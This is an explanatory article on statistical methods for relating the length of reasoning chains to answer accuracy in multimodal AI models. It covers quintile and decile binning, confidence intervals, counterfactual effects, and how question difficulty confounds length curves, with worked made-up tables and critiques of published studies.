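# Reasoning length and answer accuracy in multimodal models: what binned analyses can and cannot show

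## What is measured and which claims are at stake

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in images, video or sound as well as text. Most current ones combine a large language model with components that convert images or recordings into a form it can process, and they reply in text. Many write out their reasoning before answering. To find out whether this reasoning helps, researchers often sort a model's answers by the length of the reasoning, for instance into five equal-sized groups, and compare the share of correct answers in each group. The analysis is easy to do because it needs only the logs of an ordinary test run. People draw three different conclusions from this comparison, but it bears directly on only one of them.

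### A question, a chain and an answer

*Learn to Explain* (2022) introduced *ScienceQA*, a collection of about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions. One question, which *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses as an illustration, shows a picture of two magnets and asks whether they will attract or repel each other. A model can answer directly with option (A), attract. It can also first write that it needs to check which poles are closest, that here a north pole faces a south pole, and that unlike poles attract, and then give (A). The text the model writes before its final answer is the chain of thought, or chain for short.

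Zhang and colleagues also print an incorrect chain of reasoning. A version of their model that received no image features wrote, near the start, that two south poles were closest to each other. That false premise led it to the wrong answer, (B), even though it applied the rule for like poles correctly. The correct chain has 46 words and the incorrect one has 47, so length does not distinguish them.

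Researchers measure length in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text. A token can be a single character, a whole word or part of a word. According to Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens*, a token in Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Each magnet chain would therefore take roughly 60 to 80 tokens. Pictures and sound also become tokens (258 for a small image, 32 for each second of audio), but they are part of the input. Reasoning length counts only the tokens in the chain, not those in the question, the picture or the final answer. Model families split text differently, so their token counts are not exactly comparable.

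Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, have a compact notation for the two ways of answering. With a chain,

$$r, a = M(I, p_c, q)$$

where $M$ is the model, $I$ the image or images, $q$ the question, $p_c$ a prompt that asks for reasoning first, $r$ the chain and $a$ the answer. Without one,

$$a = M(I, p_d, q)$$

where $p_d$ might be "Please generate the answer directly." The image and the question stay the same and only the prompt changes. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in $r$.

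In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got text models to write chains of reasoning by including a few worked examples with intermediate steps in the prompt. Within about a year, *Learn to Explain* and Zhang and colleagues had extended the idea to questions with pictures. Developers then trained models to reason at length, first in text with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 (Hu et al., 2026, *CoLT*), and later in open multimodal models such as GLM-4.1V-Thinking and Kimi-VL-Thinking (*ImageNet-Think-250K*, 2025).

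Users can now often choose whether or how much a model reasons. Some vision-language models come with an Instruct mode that answers directly and a Thinking mode that writes a chain of reasoning first. Commercial services offer graded levels, such as OpenAI's "reasoning effort", which ranges from "none" to "max" on some models. These levels do not fix the length of the chain. At any given effort, OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Gemini models also adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request by default, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Claude may skip the chain entirely, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns developers that no effort level guarantees one on every request.

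In an ordinary test run, the length of each reasoning chain depends on how the model responds to the question, and nobody assigns it. This causes most of the problems with sorting answers by length.

### Three claims about length and accuracy

Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. The three claims are then:

(a) The predictive claim is that $P(\text{correct}_i \mid \text{length}_i)$, the probability that an answer is correct given the length of its reasoning chain, changes with length. If so, someone who knows only the length can better guess whether the answer is correct.

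(b) The length effect is $Y_i(\text{longer}) - Y_i(\text{shorter})$, the difference in result when the same model answers the same question with a longer chain and with a shorter one. The claim is that the extra length changes the result.

(c) The reasoning effect is $Y_i(\text{chain}) - Y_i(\text{direct})$, which compares the model's results on the same question with and without a reasoning chain. The claim is that the chain changes the result.

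For a single question, each difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. The average difference over many questions is a change in accuracy, which is what people usually mean by "the effect".

The length effect and the reasoning effect are easy to confuse because both concern "more reasoning", but they can differ. On the magnet question, a model could need sixty tokens to work out which poles face each other and gain no accuracy from the next thousand. Its reasoning effect would then be positive, and its length effect beyond those sixty tokens would be zero.

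*MMR-Life* (2026), a benchmark of questions that each involve several images, makes all three comparisons. One plot sets average response length against average accuracy across 14 models. This tests prediction at the level of whole models rather than single answers, by showing whether wordier models tend to score higher. A separate analysis raises the reasoning budget from minimal to medium to high in models that allow it, which is an attempt to measure the length effect. For models without a thinking mode, the benchmark measures the reasoning effect by comparing performance with and without a reasoning chain. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical events, makes the same kind of comparison by running each model with thinking enabled and then disabled.

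Other papers mix these claims, often within a sentence or two. *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (MERaLiON Team, 2026) plotted accuracy against chain length for questions about images and about audio. In the running text, longer chains on images "correlate with higher accuracy", but the caption reads "Visual accuracy improves with longer reasoning". The first wording is a prediction and the second, on its natural reading, is a length effect, yet both rest on the same plot. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Recognition and Understanding over Chemical Tables* (2025) sorted three models' answers into bins by token length and ended by suggesting that effective reasoning often has "an optimal response length". "Optimal" implies a length to aim for, but the bins give no evidence about what would happen if somebody aimed for it. *ThinknCheck* (2026),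 which sorted a text model's answers in much the same way, is more careful and states "Length is not causal" right next to the plot.

### What a single run leaves out

Prediction needs only what happened. The two effects need something that did not happen, and this is why they are harder to establish.

Suppose the model writes a 70-token chain about the magnets and answers correctly. The log now holds $Y_i(\text{chain})$. It does not hold $Y_i(\text{direct})$, the answer the model would have given without a chain, because on that run the model did write one. With $T_i = 1$ for a run with a chain and $T_i = 0$ for a run without, the log records

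$$Y_i = (1 - T_i)\,Y_i(\text{direct}) + T_i\,Y_i(\text{chain})$$

and one of the two terms is always multiplied by zero. The same goes for length, since a chain cannot be both longer and shorter on one run. Statisticians call the missing outcome the counterfactual: what would have happened under the alternative. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the difficulty its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. The standard case is a medical one. A patient takes the drug or the placebo, and the doctor never learns how that patient would have done on the other.

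Comparing two conditions is easier with models than with patients, because a researcher can put the same question to the same model again under the other condition. This helps a great deal, but models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the second run may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the chain. In practice, researchers compare averages over many questions or many runs, as medical researchers compare averages over many patients. Most analyses that sort answers by length have only one run per question, so they have no second condition for any question, and their long and short chains come from different questions.

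Four made-up questions show how much the claims can differ. The three middle columns list what would happen under each condition, and the last column shows the chain the model actually wrote.

| Question | Direct answer | Shorter chain | Longer chain | Chain the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | shorter |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | shorter |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | right | longer |
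| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | longer |

The log contains two short chains, both with right answers, and two long ones, one with a right answer. Accuracy is 100% for short chains and 50% for long ones. Shorter chains on all four questions would give two right answers and longer chains three, so the length effect is +25 percentage points. Direct answers would give one right answer, compared with three for the chains the model wrote, so the reasoning effect is +50 points. Accuracy falls with chain length in the log even though both effects are positive, so the drop doesn't show that the model overthinks.

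If question 3 stays wrong even with a longer chain, the accuracy gap in the log is even wider, at 100% against 0%, although the length effect is exactly zero.

The pattern in the log is driven by a confounder, which is anything that influences both the length of the chain and the correctness of the answer. In medicine, the usual example is the patient's state of health. If doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients, those who take it may recover less often than those who don't, even if the drug works. Question difficulty can be a confounder here, since a hard question may both lengthen the chain and make a correct answer less likely. Chain length can still predict correctness when there is a confounder, and the prediction may even depend on it. But an estimate of either effect is not valid unless the researcher finds some way to hold the confounder constant.

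$Y_i(\text{longer})$ is a definite quantity only if the researcher specifies how the chain gets longer. A higher effort setting, an instruction to check the picture again and a rule that stops the model from finishing early could each add 300 tokens, but there is no reason to expect the same answers from all three. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) lists among the field's standard assumptions that a treatment must not come in several versions. The same assumption also requires that one unit's outcome not depend on what happens to the others. For a model, this mostly means a fresh conversation for every question. According to Anthropic, Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer, so a question's place in a long conversation could affect its chain.

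### Why the difference matters in practice

Extra reasoning costs money. OpenAI and Anthropic both bill reasoning tokens as output, and in a sample usage record from Anthropic, 312 of 348 output tokens were thinking tokens. Google charges for thinking tokens even when the reply hits its length limit and comes back empty. A customer deciding whether to pay for a higher effort level needs to know how reasoning length affects accuracy on their own kind of question. Lower accuracy among longer responses in the logs is a poor reason to spend less on reasoning, and in the four-question example, a customer who did so would have lost a correct answer.

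Whether to switch reasoning on depends on the reasoning effect, which may differ between counting objects in a photograph and solving a geometry problem. *Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?*, a 2026 conference paper on vision-language models, notes that practitioners still lack principled ways to make this choice. It also separates two quantities that a length plot mixes together: the effect of explicit reasoning on accuracy, and the smallest token budget that suffices for a correct answer. Anthropic advises developers who steer Claude's thinking through prompts to run a representative sample of requests with and without the guidance and compare answer quality, speed and token use. This is the right sort of comparison because only the guidance changes between runs.

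If very long reasoning chains often end in wrong answers, a company can use length to choose which answers a person should check, whether or not length causes the errors. But that correlation alone doesn't justify cutting the chains short in the hope of more right answers.

The distinction probably matters most for claims that a new model makes good use of extra thinking. Papers on such models tend to report accuracy and response length together. *ThinkWise* (2026), a method for teaching multimodal models when to think, compares its models with others that write much longer responses, and offers the explanation that longer chains "may reinforce unreliable perceptual premises". This could well be right, and the magnet chain that started from two south poles is a small example. But the models also differ in their training, so a gap in accuracy between them is neither a length effect nor a reasoning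 effect as defined above. Both require one model, the same questions and a change in the reasoning alone.

Outsiders cannot always make that change. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject requests that set reasoning effort to "none", so an evaluator can compare low effort with high but cannot turn reasoning off. Asking for a direct answer in the prompt may not work either. In Anthropic's testing, that instruction did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above.

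## How answers are sorted into length quintiles

A quintile analysis turns the log of one test run into five accuracy figures. The arithmetic is easy, but most of the difficulty comes from decisions that papers tend to mention only briefly, such as which answers are ranked together and what counts as length.

### From the test log to five groups

Suppose a researcher has one multimodal model and 1,000 questions about images. The procedure is:

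1. Run the model once on each question, with the same prompt and settings throughout, and save everything it writes.
2. Count the tokens in each chain, leaving out the final answer.
3. Score each answer as right (1) or wrong (0).
4. Sort the 1,000 answers from the shortest chain to the longest.
5. Cut the sorted list at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, which here means after answers 200, 400, 600 and 800.
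6. In each of the five groups, divide the number of right answers by 200 and compute a confidence interval.

The result might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Group | Chain length in tokens | Right answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 40–210 | 132 of 200 | 66% | 59.2–72.2% |
| Q2 | 211–380 | 124 of 200 | 62% | 55.1–68.4% |
| Q3 | 381–640 | 108 of 200 | 54% | 47.1–60.8% |
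| Q4 | 641–1,250 | 100 of 200 | 50% | 43.1–56.9% |
| Q5 | 1,251–7,900 | 82 of 200 | 41% | 34.4–47.9% |

If $L_i$ is the length of chain $i$, and $c_{g-1}$ and $c_g$ are the cut points on either side of group $g$, then the accuracy of the group is

$$\hat{p}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\; c_{g-1} < L_i \le c_g} Y_i$$

where $n_g$ is the number of answers in it. This estimates $P(Y_i = 1 \mid c_{g-1} < L_i \le c_g)$, the average correctness among the answers that happened to fall in the group.

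If the researcher ran the same model on more questions of the same sort, about 41% of the answers with chains of more than 1,250 tokens should be right, as in Q5. The 41% does not predict how accurate the model would be if somebody made all 1,000 chains that long, because Q1 and Q5 contain different questions.

Grouping questions by one of their own properties is a different analysis from sorting answers by length, though the plots can look similar. *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a test on dense pages from scientific and business documents, groups its questions by the number of reasoning steps annotated for each question. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL models lose accuracy on questions with seven or more steps, while the accuracy of the reasoning-tuned Qwen3.5 models holds steady. These groups are set before any model runs, so they contain the same questions for every model, whereas length groups depend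 on each model's own answers.

Two of the six steps require more judgment than they appear to, and scoring is one of them when answers are free text. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Recognition and Understanding over Chemical Tables* used GPT-4.1-nano as the grader, which agreed with human annotators on 96.8% of a sample. That is good agreement, but it still leaves about six doubtful scores in a group of 200. These do little harm if they are spread evenly across the groups, but if the grader has more trouble finding the final answer in long replies, some of the drop in Q5 comes from grading errors.

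Some models skip the reasoning chain on some questions, so those answers have length zero. If 300 of the 1,000 answers are like this, the first cut falls among tied answers, and the software assigns some of them to Q2 more or less arbitrarily. It is cleaner to take all the zero-length answers out of the ranking and report them separately as direct answers.

### How precise the five figures are

For a group of $n$ independent answers with true accuracy $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

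$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a group of 200 answers with 50% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors either way, or 7 points. The difference between two such groups includes the error of both, so its standard error is $\sqrt{3.5^2 + 3.5^2}$, about 5 points, and its 95% interval is plus or minus 10 points.

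CharXiv, a test of chart understanding by Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), has 1,000 reasoning questions in its public validation set, and GPT-4o got 47.1% of them right. If the answers from that run were sorted into length quintiles, each would hold 200 answers, with accuracy close to 50% on average.

In the made-up table, the 25-point gap between Q1 and Q5 is far outside the margin, but none of the gaps between neighbouring quintiles is. The data would therefore fit a smooth decline about as well as a flat stretch followed by a sudden drop. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, so detecting 5-point differences requires about 800 answers per group and 4,000 questions in all.

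Picking out the highest group after seeing the results makes it easier to mistake chance for a real pattern. If the true accuracy were 50% in all five groups, the best and worst would still differ by about 8 points on average by chance. The best group would be Q2, Q3 or Q4 three times out of five, because three of the five groups are in the middle. With ten groups, a middle group would be best eight times out of ten. A peak at moderate length is therefore weak evidence unless accuracy there is well above accuracy in both the shortest and longest groups.

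The simple formula fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, because it gives an interval of almost no width. The Wilson interval, which the table above uses, avoids this by allowing for true accuracies slightly different from the observed one. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of how vision-language models combine separate facts, reports Wilson intervals for every condition. In that study, 200 right answers out of 400 give an interval from 45.1% to 54.9%. A perfect 400 out of 400 gives 99.05% to 100%, while the simple formula would give 100% with no uncertainty. Plots of accuracy against length would be much easier to judge if more of them reported an interval for each group, which takes almost no extra work.

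### Where the cuts fall

Most published studies of multimodal models sort answers into groups other than quintiles. The logic is the same, but the choice of groups can considerably change how accuracy appears to vary with length.

Many studies use bins of fixed width, such as 500 tokens, and let the number of answers vary from bin to bin. Chain lengths usually have a long right tail, so most answers fall into a few bins. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) ran a large text model, Qwen3-235B, on 15 sets of medical questions without a limit on thinking. Most chains took 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but some went past 10,000. With bins 1,000 tokens wide, a run like this has one or two crowded bins and many nearly empty ones. A bin with ten answers and 50% accuracy has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 30 points, but its dot on a line plot is the same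 size as the others.

The chemistry study binned the answers of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and InternVL3 to questions about the function of a table in an experiment, such as the effect of a particular ligand. Overall accuracy was 37% for GPT-4.1, 72% for Gemini and 30% for InternVL3. Accuracy tended to peak at moderate lengths and then level off or fall. The paper notes that sample counts drop sharply at the extremes, which limits confidence in those bins. This caveat is in an appendix, but it bears directly on the conclusion that a good response is "neither too short nor excessively long", because that is a claim about the extremes.

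*Diagnosing Visual Reasoning* (2025) plots accuracy for QVQ, an open visual reasoning model, along with the number of right and wrong answers in each token range. The plot has no error bars, but readers can work them out from these counts. Both the counts and the accuracy tend to decline as chains get longer, and beyond about 2,000 tokens further reasoning came with no gain. (The run capped answers at 4,000 tokens, which causes a separate problem with the longest group.) *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) has similar plots for text models, with the counts averaged over several random seeds. Averaging reduces the noise from the model's random choice of words but adds no questions, so a bin with answers to only a few questions remains unreliable however many seeds are used.

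Fixed boundaries have the advantage that "under 300 tokens" means the same for every model. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) makes good use of this. It divides test questions into two groups according to whether VAPO-Thinker-7B wrote fewer or more than 300 tokens on them, then compares differently trained versions of the model on the same groups. In most binned analyses, the questions in each group change with the model. This is the case in *Vision-aligned Latent Reasoning for Multi-modal Large Language Model* (2026), which groups answers by generated length.

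Quintiles avoid empty bins, but their widths are very unequal. In the made-up table, Q1 spans 170 tokens and Q5 spans more than 6,600, so the Q5 average would hide a steep fall in accuracy among the very longest chains. Deciles show the tail in more detail, but 1,000 questions then leave only 100 answers per group, and the interval for a difference between two groups widens from plus or minus 10 points to plus or minus 14.

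Another way to deal with thin bins is to average each one with its neighbours. A figure in the CharXiv paper by Wang and colleagues is an early multimodal example. It plots response length against correctness for the reasoning questions and colours each length bin by the average accuracy of that bin and the two on each side, so adjacent colours share four of their five bins. This reduces noise where there are few answers, but it also spreads a sudden drop in accuracy over several bins, so the colours change gradually whether or not accuracy does. Two colours are independent only if their bins are at least five apart.

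That figure comes from an earlier generation of models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and the others did not write a separate reasoning chain, so the lengths are those of whole responses. Output limits also varied, from 100 tokens for one version of LLaVA 1.6 to about 1,000 for GPT-4o, so one model's longest responses could be short for another.

### Which answers share a ranking

Most multimodal evaluations combine several benchmarks, and chain lengths differ greatly between them. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) lists average lengths for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

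| Benchmark | Kind of question | Mean chain length (standard deviation), tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU Pro Vision | college-level exam questions | 1,879 (1,952) |
| MathVista | mathematics with pictures | 1,373 (2,317) |
| OK-VQA | general knowledge about photographs | 295 (408) |
| Oxford Pets | breeds of cats and dogs | 128 (214) |

If a researcher ranks all these answers together, Q1 will probably consist largely of pet questions and Q5 largely of exam and mathematics questions, so the length curve will mostly compare benchmarks. Ranking answers within each benchmark before combining the five groups gives Q1 and Q5 the same mix of tasks. However, Q5 then no longer corresponds to a particular length. It could include both a 400-token chain about a spaniel and a 4,000-token chain about organic chemistry, since each is long for its benchmark.

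Both rankings are valid. The ranking across the whole test suits someone who wants to flag doubtful answers in a mixed stream of requests and knows only the answers' length. Supporting a claim about how a model handles long reasoning requires at least the ranking within benchmarks.

The same choice arises when an analysis covers several models. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and InternVL3.5-8B differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, but InternVL's chains are about twenty times as long. If their answers were ranked together, nearly all of Claude's would fall in the short groups and nearly all of InternVL's in the long ones. The pooled curve would look flat regardless of how length relates to accuracy within each model. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) found that larger vision-language models, from 4 to 8 to 32 billion parameters,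 wrote systematically shorter responses on easy, medium and hard questions. Since larger models also tend to be more accurate, pooling these models would make short chains look more accurate even if length and accuracy were unrelated within each model. Ranking answers within each model avoids this problem.

The narrowest option is to have the model answer each question several times and rank the answers within the question, as *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) does with text models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) instead rescales the lengths for each problem to run from 0 to 1 before binning them. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), perhaps the closest multimodal study to a quintile analysis, ranks five answers to each question by length, so every rank holds exactly a fifth of the answers. Part of the study resized the images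 to five resolutions, from 128 to 2,048 pixels a side. Accuracy fell steadily as reasoning got longer at every resolution, and the five curves largely overlapped. However, these ranks divide each question's answers into fifths rather than the whole test's, so comparing them is different from comparing Q1 to Q5.

### What counts as length

Length is usually measured in tokens, but sometimes in words or characters. The choice rarely matters for one model on one kind of question, because a chain with more characters nearly always has more tokens, so the ranking barely changes. It matters more when comparing models, because their tokenizers split text differently. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in CharXiv by counting every model's responses with GPT-4o's tokenizer. This measures all models in the same unit, but the counts no longer match the tokens that each model produced and that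 its users pay for.

*Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in characters. Wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters and right ones 3,648, and the paper proposes 5,000 characters as a practical threshold for confidence. These figures give the average length for each result, whereas a length curve gives the average result at each length. Converting one to the other requires the number of right and wrong answers. The reported test statistics (t = −2.74, p = 0.032) imply only about six degrees of freedom, so the average for wrong answers probably rests on about seven of them. A few very long reasoning chains could account for most of the gap, and seven errors are far too few to set a threshold.

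Length also depends on which text is counted. The chemistry study measures "response (or 'thinking') length" for a set of models that includes GPT-4.1, which has no separate thinking stage. If the count includes the final answer, a model that reaches a conclusion in a few steps and then explains it at length can get the same count as one that needed many steps.

Some commercial models hide their reasoning chains or show only a summary. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MM-THEBench*, tested 14 multimodal models on 1,340 questions about images and videos, and could not see the chains of GPT-5, o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models. They asked these four to write out their reasoning step by step in the reply and analysed that text. It probably differs from the hidden chains in content as well as wording. On the image questions, 33% to 40% of the written-out steps matched a necessary step in the annotation,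 compared with 17% to 26% for the models with visible chains, which suggests that the written-out reasoning has fewer detours. Ranking answers by the length of this text, or of a provider's summary, therefore uses the length of an explanation rather than that of the hidden chain. If the provider reports the number of reasoning tokens, that number is a better basis for the ranking, even though outsiders cannot read the chain.

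For the visible chains, Huang and colleagues divided the number of tokens a model generated by the length of the annotated reference chain for the same question. This relative measure is sensible because 600 tokens may be a lot for a question with two necessary steps and very little for one with ten. They then correlated relative length with the rate of hallucination, meaning content in the chain that conflicts with the image, the facts or the logic of the argument. Across five models, the Pearson correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 for perception errors and from 0.05 to 0.23 for reasoning errors.

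All of these correlations are weak. The largest is 0.23, and squaring it shows that relative length accounts for about 5% of the variation in reasoning errors for that model and less for the other four. The text describes the perception correlations as generally non-significant, but the table marks them as significant for four of the five models. Both descriptions are understandable because, with more than a thousand questions, even a correlation of 0.06 can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

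The result is also weak evidence about accuracy, because Huang and colleagues found that errors of perception in the chain often leave the final answer correct. More hallucination therefore does not necessarily mean more wrong answers. A single correlation cannot show how accuracy changes across the range of lengths. If accuracy rose up to a middle length and then fell by the same amount, the correlation would be close to zero, while five length groups would show the rise and fall.

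### Ten groups on MATH-500

The clearest published table of this type covers text models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran four reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and drew three answers per problem. They sorted each model's 450 answers into deciles by word count. Ranking within one model and one benchmark avoids both kinds of mixing described above.

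DeepSeek-R1's accuracy reaches 93.3% in the third and fourth deciles and falls to 44.4% in the longest. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, falls from 91.1% to 24.4%. QwQ-32B falls less, from 93.3% to 73.3%. (The table lists this drop as 26.6 points, but that is the drop to the eighth and ninth deciles. The correct figure is 20.0.) The paper calls the relationship "essentially flat" for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which scores 84.4% in the longest decile.

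Because each decile holds 45 answers, joining them in pairs gives exact quintiles of 90:

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Longest decile alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.6% | 93.3% | 84.4% | 82.2% | 53.3% | 44.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 71.1% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77.8% | 87.8% | 77.8% | 74.4% | 37.8% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 96.7% | 83.3% | 75.6% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

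For DeepSeek-R1 and the small model related to it, the main finding still holds when answers are grouped into quintiles, though the final drop looks less severe. Qwen3's accuracy is hard to describe as "flat", because it falls by about 20 points between Q1 and Q3 and then stays level. The decile figures also show this fall, from 100% in the second decile to 68.9% in the ninth, but it is easy to miss when comparing only the peak with the last decile, where accuracy partly recovers. Qwen3's accuracy does not collapse in the longest chains, which is probably what the authors meant by "flat".

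If we treat the 45 answers in each decile as independent, DeepSeek-R1's fall from 42 right answers to 20 is about 49 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 16, so the difference is real. The rise from 36 right answers in the first decile to 42 in the third is 13 points, with a margin of 14. The fall in the paper's "inverted U" is therefore well supported, but the rise is doubtful. R1-Distill's accuracy goes from 84.4% in the first decile down to 71.1% in the second and up to 91.1% in the third, which looks more like sampling error than a curve. Qwen3's drop of 15.6 points from its best decile to its longest is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the best of ten groups this size would beat the last by about 9 points on average even if length and accuracy were unrelated.

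The true margins are wider because the answers aren't independent. The three answers to an easy problem will often all be short and correct, so a decile of 45 answers may provide little more evidence than one answer to each of 15 problems. The usual remedy is a bootstrap by problem. The researcher draws 150 problems at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, keeps all three answers to each, and recomputes every group's accuracy. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of a group's results form its interval. Zhai and colleagues do this for their paper's main measure, the share of a chain that a model could have left out, but they report no intervals for the deciles.

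Answers in the same decile also differ greatly in length between models. The longest tenth averages 4,525 words for DeepSeek-R1 and 8,898 for Qwen3. Qwen3's average exceeds the paper's stated cap of 8,192 tokens per answer, even though a word normally takes at least one token, so either the cap or the unit must differ from what the paper states. A wrong unit would hardly affect the ranking, but if Qwen3 had a looser cap, some of the contrast with DeepSeek-R1 could come from answers that were cut off.

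Another explanation, which Zhai and colleagues suggest, is that an unusually long chain from DeepSeek-R1 is a sign that the model is struggling, whereas Qwen3 and QwQ routinely write long chains, so their long chains mean little. This may be right, and it would explain why length is a useful warning sign for some models and a poor one for others. But the deciles would look much the same if DeepSeek-R1 wrote its longest chains on the hardest problems and would have failed them at any length.

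## How question difficulty distorts the length curve

Hard questions may lead to both longer reasoning chains and more wrong answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), a study of text models, names this as a source of spurious correlations between length and accuracy. It can exaggerate a decline in accuracy as chains get longer, or produce one even when longer reasoning helps on every question.

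### Accuracy that falls while length helps

Suppose a test has 500 easy and 500 hard questions, and the model usually writes more on the hard ones. After a researcher sorts the answers into quintiles of 200, 10% of the questions in Q1 are hard, compared with 90% in Q5. Suppose also that length really does help, so that each step up in quintile adds 2 percentage points on easy questions and 2 on hard ones. The numbers are again made up:

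| Group | Share of hard questions | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall accuracy | Reweighted to half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10% | 80% | 30% | 75% | 55% |
| Q2 | 30% | 82% | 32% | 67% | 57% |
| Q3 | 50% | 84% | 34% | 59% | 59% |
| Q4 | 70% | 86% | 36% | 51% | 61% |
| Q5 | 90% | 88% | 38% | 43% | 63% |

Overall accuracy is an average weighted by the mix of questions, so in Q5 it is 0.1 × 88% + 0.9 × 38% = 43%. An ordinary length curve shows only overall accuracy, which falls by 32 points even though accuracy rises by 8 points on both kinds of question.

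Let $h_g$ be the share of hard questions in group $g$, $E_g$ the accuracy on easy questions, and $D$ the gap between easy and hard accuracy, which is 50 points in every group. Then

$$\hat{p}_g = (1-h_g)E_g + h_g(E_g - D) = E_g - h_g D$$

and the change from Q1 to Q5 is

$$\hat{p}_5 - \hat{p}_1 = (E_5 - E_1) - (h_5 - h_1)D = 8 - 0.8 \times 50 = -32$$

The first term is the true change and the second is the distortion. If the gap differs between the two groups, the same split works, but the second term uses the average of the two gaps and the first weights the easy and hard changes by the average hard share.

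A much smaller imbalance can hide an 8-point gain. The hard share only has to rise by 8/50, or 16 percentage points. With 42% hard questions in Q1 and 58% in Q5, accuracy would be 59% in both groups, and length would appear to make no difference. The distortion reverses if a model stops reasoning early on the questions that are hardest for it. Hard questions then collect in Q1, and the curve makes long reasoning look better than it is.

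Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup vanishes or reverses in the combined data. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a smaller case from text benchmarks, in an analysis of how often an error in a chain carries through to the answer. Overall, late errors carry through less often than early ones (22.5% against 33.5%), but among chains with three or four steps left after the error, they do so more often (30.6% against 29.4%). The paper traces this to BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks with short chains and a high rate of such errors, which makes up a large share of that subgroup. The split itself introduced this imbalance, so dividing data by one variable does not rule out distortion from another. BBH also shows that harder tasks do not always have longer chains.

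The last column of the worked table shows the usual correction, which statisticians call standardization. The researcher computes accuracy separately for easy and hard questions in each quintile, then averages the two using the same weights in every quintile. The natural weights are the shares of easy and hard questions in the whole test, which here are half each. The corrected curve rises from 55% to 63%, which is the 8-point gain built into the example.

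Standardization makes the estimate less precise, because Q1 has only 20 hard questions and they now count for half of its figure. In this example, the corrected rise of 8 points has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 13, while the misleading fall of 32 has a margin of only 9. A researcher with 1,000 questions could therefore be sure of the misleading fall but unable to distinguish the corrected rise from a flat line. Reducing the corrected rise's margin to 8 points would take about 2,700 questions.

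### Do multimodal chains lengthen on hard questions?

Hard questions lower accuracy by definition. Whether they also lengthen the reasoning chain depends on the model and has to be measured.

Puzzles give the cleanest test, because their makers can set the difficulty before any model runs. In the Largest Circle Puzzle, from *An Analysis of Reasoning Length Scaling and Positional Effects*, the number of circles sets the difficulty. The model has to work out which circles are connected and compare their sizes. As the number of circles increased, accuracy declined steadily and chains typically grew longer, for some models roughly in proportion to the number of circles. The paper reports this growth only for puzzles that the models solved, which rules out the explanation that chains grow only because models produce rambling chains when they fail. But a length curve also includes wrong answers,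 and their lengths could follow a different pattern.

The task in *m2sv* is to use a street photograph and a map of the same intersection to identify which labelled direction the camera was facing. To measure difficulty, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) timed human volunteers on 200 of these questions and divided the questions into thirds by median response time. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning chains lengthened steadily from the easiest third to the hardest, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 65% to 50%. For this model, a length curve would probably slope downward even if length had no effect on accuracy. Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking also tended to write more on harder questions, but less consistently.

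The small models in the study behaved differently. Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct wrote long chains whose length showed no consistent trend across the three difficulty groups. After Shin and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of good reasoning, its chains became much shorter and nearly constant in length across the groups, and they stayed that way after reinforcement learning. If average length does not vary with difficulty, each quintile should get a similar share of hard questions, which removes most of this distortion from the length curve. Accuracy on the full validation set rose from 34.3% to 43.9% over the two rounds of training, so a model can improve without writing longer chains on hard questions.

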